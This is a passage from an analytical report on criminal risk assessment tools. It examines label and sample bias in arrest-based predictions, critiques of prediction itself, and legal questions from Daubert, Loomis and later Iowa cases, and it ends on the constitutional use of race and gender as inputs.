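Risk assessment tools predict arrests or convictions, which this report has so far treated as if they were the same as reoffending. But the police don't catch everyone equally, and the resulting error in the recorded outcome is a form of label bias. Suppose 30 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and the police arrest two-thirds of the reoffenders in the first and one-third in the second. A tool that predicts arrest perfectly will estimate the risk at 20 percent in the first and 10 percent in the second. It will also pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrest records.

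Label bias is the most serious problem for the threshold rule, and Corbett-Davies and Goel call it perhaps the biggest obstacle to fair machine learning. More data of the same kind can't fix it, and neither can equalizing error rates, since researchers compute those rates from the same arrests.

The chapter advises developers to predict arrests for violent crime, on the grounds that these are likely to be less distorted than arrests for drug offences. The evidence for this difference is decent. Studies have found that black and Hispanic people who commit drug crimes are considerably more likely to be arrested than white people who do the same. For violent crime, Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who noted that the racial mix of people arrested matches what victims report and what people admit to in surveys. They also cite a 2003 study that found white offenders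 somewhat more likely than black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault.

Later evidence makes the advice look less safe. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) examined police records of violent incidents in 16 states. They found that racial disparities in the chance of arrest differed in size and even direction by type of crime, and that arrest rates varied a lot from place to place. Arrests could therefore match victims' reports nationally because errors cancel out, but those errors may not cancel out in a particular county. Goel now cites the paper as evidence that the gap between arrests and offending is not random. Arrests for violent crime are probably still a better target for prediction than all arrests, but a developer would need to check them locally and by type of offence.

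The advice is also hard to follow because violence is rare, a problem Pollanen describes. In ProPublica's data, police rearrested only 21 percent of the black defendants and 17 percent of the white defendants whom COMPAS had flagged for violence. Many tools count any new arrest, including those for drug offences, which gives developers more outcome data but of lower quality.

Sample bias is a mismatch between the people a tool was built on and the people it is applied to. For example, developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool on data from 452 Ohio defendants, and courts across the country now use it. Larger samples help, and simple formulas may too, because they are less likely to pick up patterns specific to one place. Even a county's own data can become unrepresentative. If the county adopts a tool as part of a bail reform that changes which defendants come before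 a judge, the old cases no longer represent the new ones. A small county may not have enough cases to rebuild the tool.

### When more information makes a score worse

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which first circulated in 2023, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that an extra fact can improve a tool's predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime. So it is not always best to use every available fact, although the earlier redlining example seems to support doing so, because leaving facts out can hide discrimination.

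Suppose two men each have three prior arrests. One lives where the police catch one offence in two, and the other where they catch one in ten. The first man has probably committed about six offences and the second about thirty. If where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, the first man is safer. But he is more likely to be arrested for any new offence, so a tool that uses addresses to predict arrest will rate him as more dangerous. Without the addresses, it would rate the two men equally, which is still wrong but less wrong than rating the first man as more dangerous.

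The rule that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive is to leave out a fact if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, it goes up with arrests and down with crime, or the reverse. In symbols, leave out Z if

sign[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = − sign[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

Y is true reoffending, Y′ is the recorded arrest, Z is the extra fact, and X is the set of facts already in the model. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. When the condition holds and predicted arrest changes linearly with Z for any given X, leaving Z out of the model does not increase its average squared error on true reoffending. The old advice that more information helps still holds when arrests differ from crime only by random noise unrelated to X and Z.

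The rule is hard to use because a county can calculate how arrests vary with neighbourhood but has no record of true offending, so it has to assume whether the link between neighbourhood and offending is positive or negative. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested different assumptions on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, keeping the real arrests and simulating the crimes. The model without location predicted crime better when they assumed that, for a given age and arrest record, people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less. When they assumed a strong enough link in the other direction, including location improved the predictions.

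They also gave a medical example in which the records included a measure closer to the true outcome. Hospitals use predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, although they want to find the sickest. The researchers trained one model on 150 facts and another on 128 of them, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the program, and it enrolled more black patients.

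When the labels are biased, the chapter's instruction to "estimate risk as well as possible" is no longer purely technical, because the statistician needs a view about how the police work to decide what goes into the model. Facts with no obvious direct bearing on risk, such as neighbourhood, deserve particular suspicion.

### Whether to predict at all

Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that better labels would not be enough, because the problem lies in prediction itself. Any forecast uses the past to guess the future, so in an unequal society it will carry old inequalities forward even if crimes are recorded perfectly. If poverty and segregation have raised one group's risk, courts that rely on an accurate score will jail more of that group, which may make their prospects even worse. Mayson doesn't conclude that courts should go back to intuition, since a judge's guess has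 the same problem and is harder to inspect.

In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Barabas and colleagues object to the purpose of the tools. They want researchers to use data to find out what drives people into crime and what might help, instead of forecasting who will commit it. Green wants reformers to look beyond the single decision to the conditions that make groups' risks differ and the harm that follows from a high score. On that view, people who debate error rates in bail decisions take for granted that defendants with the highest scores should be jailed.

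In reply, the chapter separates the estimate of risk from the decision about how to respond. A judge need not detain a defendant who has a 20 percent chance of committing violence. The court might instead provide supervision, drug treatment or a lift to the courthouse, and a legislature that thinks jail does too much damage can raise the cut-off for detention or abolish detention for most charges. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Barabas and colleagues approvingly on this point. This distinction is a fair reply to anyone who treats a risk score as a decision to punish, and it fits Mayson's own preference for responding to risk with support.

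Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 black and 5,000 white defendants, where the black defendants tend to live further away. Getting as many people as possible to court produces 730 extra appearances and gives black defendants about 30 percent of the rides. Giving black defendants half the rides produces 710. When the researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19 percent picked the option that kept the most people out of jail overall. No fairness formula settles such a choice, and the researchers don't claim that one does.

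In a courthouse, it is harder to separate the estimate of risk from the response. Someone has already chosen which outcome to predict, and a tool that predicts arrest encourages judges to respond to the risk of arrest. More importantly, risk scores don't measure how a response would change what a defendant does. This limitation, which complicated the Utah results, matters for choosing help as well as for setting cash bail. A man likely to miss court because he has no car may need only a ride, while another with the same score may not use the rides he is offered. And in a county with a jail but no treatment program, judges can't offer treatment, however carefully they separate the estimate from the response.

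## Legality: standards for risk evidence, and race and gender as inputs

The US Supreme Court has set two very different standards for expert predictions. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), it upheld a Texas death sentence after two psychiatrists told the jury that Thomas Barefoot would be violent again, although neither had examined him. The American Psychiatric Association had warned the Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three. The Court allowed them anyway, reasoning that the defence could cross-examine the psychiatrists and the jury could decide how much their opinions were worth.

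Ten years later, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a civil suit over a morning-sickness drug, the Court told federal trial judges to screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. The judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. The evidence must also fit the case, meaning that it must help answer the legal question at issue.

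Courts seldom apply this test to risk scores, because the rules of evidence mostly don't apply at bail hearings or sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined for that reason to consider the defendant's argument that COMPAS would fail *Daubert*. The chapter proposes that courts apply *Daubert*'s standards at bail and sentencing too. A bail hearing may last only minutes, but a tool's validity is much the same question in every case, so a court could hold one full hearing on it and rely on the result until the tool or the population changed.

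A more serious difficulty is that nobody screens a judge's intuition. In *Principles of Risk Assessment*, Slobogin prefers tools to unstructured judgment but concludes that they will rarely meet the requirements he thinks the law should impose. If courts excluded every tool that failed, judges could rely on intuition instead, which usually predicts worse. The proposal makes more sense if a state without a valid forecast also may not detain people as risky, but that would be a much bigger change in the law.

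### The four questions of fit

The chapter breaks fit down into four questions: what is the probability, of what behavior, over what period, and given what intervention?

A perfectly calibrated tool could still fail to measure what the law requires a judge to decide. The young man in the invented county belongs to a group in which 45 percent of people were arrested again within a year. Suppose the law lets the county detain only defendants who will probably commit serious violence before trial, and trials start within three months. The 45 percent figure is too low to mean "probably", even though it includes arrests for shoplifting as well as violence and covers a year instead of three months. It also comes from people released under the county's usual conditions, so the judge can't tell from it what the man would do with an ankle monitor.

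Real tools have similar problems. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a twelve-factor tool used widely in Canada, estimates the chance of violence within seven years. Slobogin points out that many sentence ranges end well before then, and that the tool's original research counted a simple assault as violence. He would have preventive sentences reviewed about once a year, so even the two-year forecasts of some other tools would be too long. The VRAG also does not help a court decide whether a halfway house or outpatient treatment would be enough, whereas the HCR-20 covers risk management.

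Legal standards must define how high the probability has to be, but they are often vague. Jurors in Texas capital cases, for example, must find beyond a reasonable doubt that there is "a probability" of future violence. Slobogin notes that this technically requires the state to prove only a 51 percent chance.

He also suggests that courts should require an AUC of about 0.75 before a tool can affect confinement. He takes the number from the "clear and convincing" standard of proof, which lawyers conventionally put at 75 percent certainty. The analogy is loose because AUC doesn't measure how likely the feared event is. The invented county's tool has an AUC of 0.70, not far below his mark, yet fewer than half of its high-risk group had a new arrest. Slobogin would also require an adequate probability of the event itself.

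### Loomis's three claims

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that were high on all three risk scales, and a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

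Loomis first claimed that he could not check the accuracy of his score because the company kept its formula secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

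The chapter finds this inadequate, because a defendant who can check the facts still can't check how the formula uses them. If the young man in the invented county missed court because he was in hospital, his lawyer can show that the one point he got for it moved him from medium to high risk. If the weights were secret, the lawyer could prove that he had been in hospital, but not that the missed court date had changed his risk level. ProPublica was able to test COMPAS without the formula by comparing scores with later arrests, but that kind of study requires thousands of cases and is beyond most defence lawyers.

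The court also had mixed evidence about whether COMPAS worked. Skeem had co-written a 2007 report for California's prison system that found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending by the state's inmates. A 2010 California study was more favourable to the general scale, but the violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin had not finished its own validation study. The court said it was in no position to judge the reliability of this research. It instead required presentence reports to include warnings about the tool's secrecy, the missing Wisconsin study and the doubts about race, among other things. A warning that a score may be inaccurate doesn't show a judge how far to discount it. Under *Daubert*, the trial court would have had to judge the reliability of the research.

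Loomis's second claim was that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualized sentence because the tool describes groups. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. It still allowed judges to consider the scores as one factor among several, and said it expected them to use their discretion, just as corrections staff should disregard scores that don't match other facts.

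The chapter objects that all prediction draws on experience with other people. A judge who considers a young man with a long record dangerous is also generalizing from a group, but without having counted how many of its members reoffended. Slobogin calls it a fallacy to think that group data can't inform a judgment about an individual. The court's advice also encourages overrides, which usually make predictions less accurate. Loomis's claim is stronger as a point about punishment, because even an accurate score can be a poor reason to give him a longer sentence than he deserves.

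The court said judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to help decide whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but not to determine whether to imprison someone. The distinction it tried to draw is hard to follow, because for a person on the border between prison and probation these are the same decision.

In his third claim, Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with a reference group of the same sex. The court didn't decide who was right. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

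But the effect on accuracy depends on how a tool uses gender. If COMPAS ranked women only against other women, a woman with a high score could still be less dangerous than a man with a lower one. The court also had no equal protection claim before it, because Loomis argued only that the use of gender denied him due process. The chapter accepts the statistical argument for using gender but argues that the constitutional question needs a fuller answer.

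### What courts and rulemakers have done since

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. Courts in neighbouring Iowa have since said more about who has to prove what.

In May 2018, the Iowa Court of Appeals ruled that a judge should not have considered risk tools when sentencing Sean Gordon, because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorized their use, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018). The chapter quotes this ruling, but the Iowa Supreme Court vacated it that December, holding that Gordon had not properly raised his due process claim at sentencing. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) describes two companion cases in which the court avoided the constitutional question in the same way.

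The Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024) shows how hard it can be for a defendant to raise the issue successfully. Demetrias Martin faced a mandatory minimum of between 50 and 70 percent of a 25-year robbery sentence, and the law required the judge to consider "a validated risk assessment". The presentence report rated his risk of violent reoffending as high, without explaining how the tool reached that result. His lawyer objected that Martin had no way to challenge the score. The judge said she gave it little weight because she didn't know what went into it either, and imposed the 70 percent minimum.

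The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It said that Martin needed evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in the tool, and that his lawyer could have called the report's author to testify. It left open what the state must do to show that a tool is validated, because Martin had not raised the issue in time. The opinion quotes Slobogin's demand for methods that are legally relevant, accurate and fairly applied, but the court requires the defendant to show that a method falls short. Under *Daubert*, the side offering the evidence must show that it is reliable. That difference matters a great deal to a defendant who has only a one-paragraph summary and no expert.

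Iowa's appeals court continued to hear such cases in 2025. In February, it rejected a challenge to a risk assessment because the defendant had not preserved it for appeal. In March, it upheld the sentence in *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen* (2025). Allen had complained that the tool counted him as unemployed before prison, although he now had a prison job. He was objecting to how well the score fit him as much as to its fairness, since a score based on old facts may not describe the person being sentenced.

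Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which may at first appear to do what the chapter calls for, would apply the requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. After public comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft but in May recommended no action for now. The committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

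Even if Rule 707 passed, it would do little for people like Loomis and Martin. Federal Rule 1101 exempts bail and sentencing from nearly all the evidence rules, and Rule 707 would not change that. The federal rules also don't bind state courts, which handle most criminal cases.

### The statistical case for using race and gender

Anti-classification is the rule that a tool may not use protected traits such as race or gender, or their proxies. Goel and his coauthors argue that following this rule can make a tool less accurate and less fair.

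In Broward County, women who scored 6 on COMPAS reoffended about as often as men who scored 4. If a court detained everyone who scored 5 or more, it would jail these women and release the equally risky men. A tool could avoid this by including gender in the formula or by using separate scales for men and women, as the federal prison tool PATTERN does.

The argument for using race rests on feature bias, which is error in the recorded facts used for prediction. If the police are twice as likely to catch a drug offence by a black person as one by a white person, two drug arrests for a black defendant indicate about as much offending as one for a white defendant. A tool that ignores race will treat the black defendant's record as worse. Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, repeats an anecdote from Mayson, who practised law in New Orleans, where three arrests caused little concern if the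 defendant was black but made a white defendant "really bad news!"

Adding race to the formula doesn't fix feature bias if the outcome is also measured by arrests, because label bias probably distorts later arrests in the same way as past ones. The data may then show that two past arrests predict the same risk for both groups, or even that being black raises the risk. The correction works only with an outcome that is less distorted than the arrest record.

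### Equal protection and sex

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection of the laws, which courts apply more strictly to some distinctions than to others. Most distinctions need only a rational basis. A state that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. Classification by sex gets intermediate scrutiny, which is somewhat less demanding but still requires a strong justification.

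The chapter analyses gender more fully than race. The main precedent against using gender as an input is *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had statistics showing that young men were arrested for drunk driving more often than young women, but the Court thought the link between gender and drunk driving was too weak to justify the distinction.

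Slobogin thinks using gender in a risk tool could pass the same test. He argues that the Oklahoma figures may have reflected police who arrested drunk young men but escorted drunk young women home, and that the state has a stronger interest in preventing violence and unnecessary imprisonment than in controlling beer sales. He admits that two employment cases weigh against this view. In both, the Court barred employers from giving women worse pension terms, even though the statistics showing that women live longer on average were accurate. Ohio and Tennessee also have statutes against considering gender in sentencing.

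Sonja Starr, a law professor, argued in 2014 that courts should not sentence people by group averages. A tool that includes gender will always rate a man as higher risk than an otherwise identical woman, however unusual he is among men. She makes a similar argument about unemployment and other markers of poverty, citing *Bearden v. Georgia*, a 1983 case about an offender who couldn't pay a fine. Slobogin replies that *Bearden* stops courts only from using poverty as the sole reason for imprisonment.

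Leaving gender out doesn't stop a tool from relying on group averages, because women then get scores based on data mostly about men. Starr's objection is therefore weaker at a bail hearing, where risk is the main issue and a court that ignores gender will jail some women for no good reason. It is stronger at sentencing, where a man can reasonably object if being male gets him a longer prison sentence than a woman who committed the same crime and has the same record.

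### Race after *Buck* and *SFFA*

Race is harder to defend as an input. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a psychologist had testified at Duane Buck's capital sentencing in Texas that Buck was more likely to be violent because he was black. The Supreme Court said that "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are," and that it would be plainly unconstitutional for a state to make the psychologist's argument.

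Taken literally, that sentence would also rule out age and most other risk factors that aren't crimes. The chapter treats it as a statement about race, not about risk assessment in general. Slobogin had already interpreted it the same way in *Principles of Risk Assessment*, noting that the Court has upheld death sentences based on dangerousness. That interpretation is probably right about age, but it doesn't help someone who wants to include race in a tool. The Court didn't even discuss whether the state's interest in safety might justify using race.

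Slobogin treats the use of race to correct for biased policing as a separate case. In his view, adjusting a black defendant's arrest record removes an error that the government itself caused, so it should not violate equal protection. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended most race-conscious university admissions, makes that argument harder to win. The Court recognized remedying past discrimination as a compelling interest only for specific, identified violations of the law, which a developer would struggle to show with general statistics on drug arrests. It also said that race may not count against anyone, and a white defendant ranked as higher risk because of the correction would rely on that rule. The case was about admissions, so its effect on risk tools is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

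A tool that leaves race out can still rate many more black defendants as high risk. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), that disparate impact alone does not violate equal protection. A challenger must show that the government intended to discriminate, and Slobogin expects such challenges to fail because developers probably want to avoid unequal results. The chapter doesn't develop this doctrine. This omission matters because no mainstream tool uses race openly, and most racial complaints about the tools concern disparate impact.

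Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie have proposed using race while building a model in order to remove its influence from the scores. In a simple version, the developer first fits a formula that includes race:

risk = a + b × (missed court dates) + g × (race)

When scoring defendants, the developer then enters the same average value for race for everyone, so nobody's score depends on their own race. This differs from leaving race out at the start. If missed court dates are more common among black defendants, a formula without race will give missed dates a weight of b + g × d, where d measures how strongly race and missed dates go together. If b is 5 percentage points, g is 10 and d is 0.1, that formula adds 6 points of risk for each missed date, one of them only because missed dates partly stand in for race. Yang and Dobbie's method removes that point. Slobogin reports that they did this in the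 pretrial setting with little loss of predictive accuracy.

The method doesn't correct feature bias, because every defendant's drug arrests still get the same weight. It can also make scores less well calibrated when the groups' recorded reoffending differs for reasons the other facts don't capture. This change in calibration may be an improvement if the gap comes from differences in policing, and a loss if it comes from differences in offending. The method's legal advantage is that two defendants with the same record get the same score whatever their race. A court could still object that the developer used race to choose the weights, and after *SFFA* a cautious county might avoid the method.
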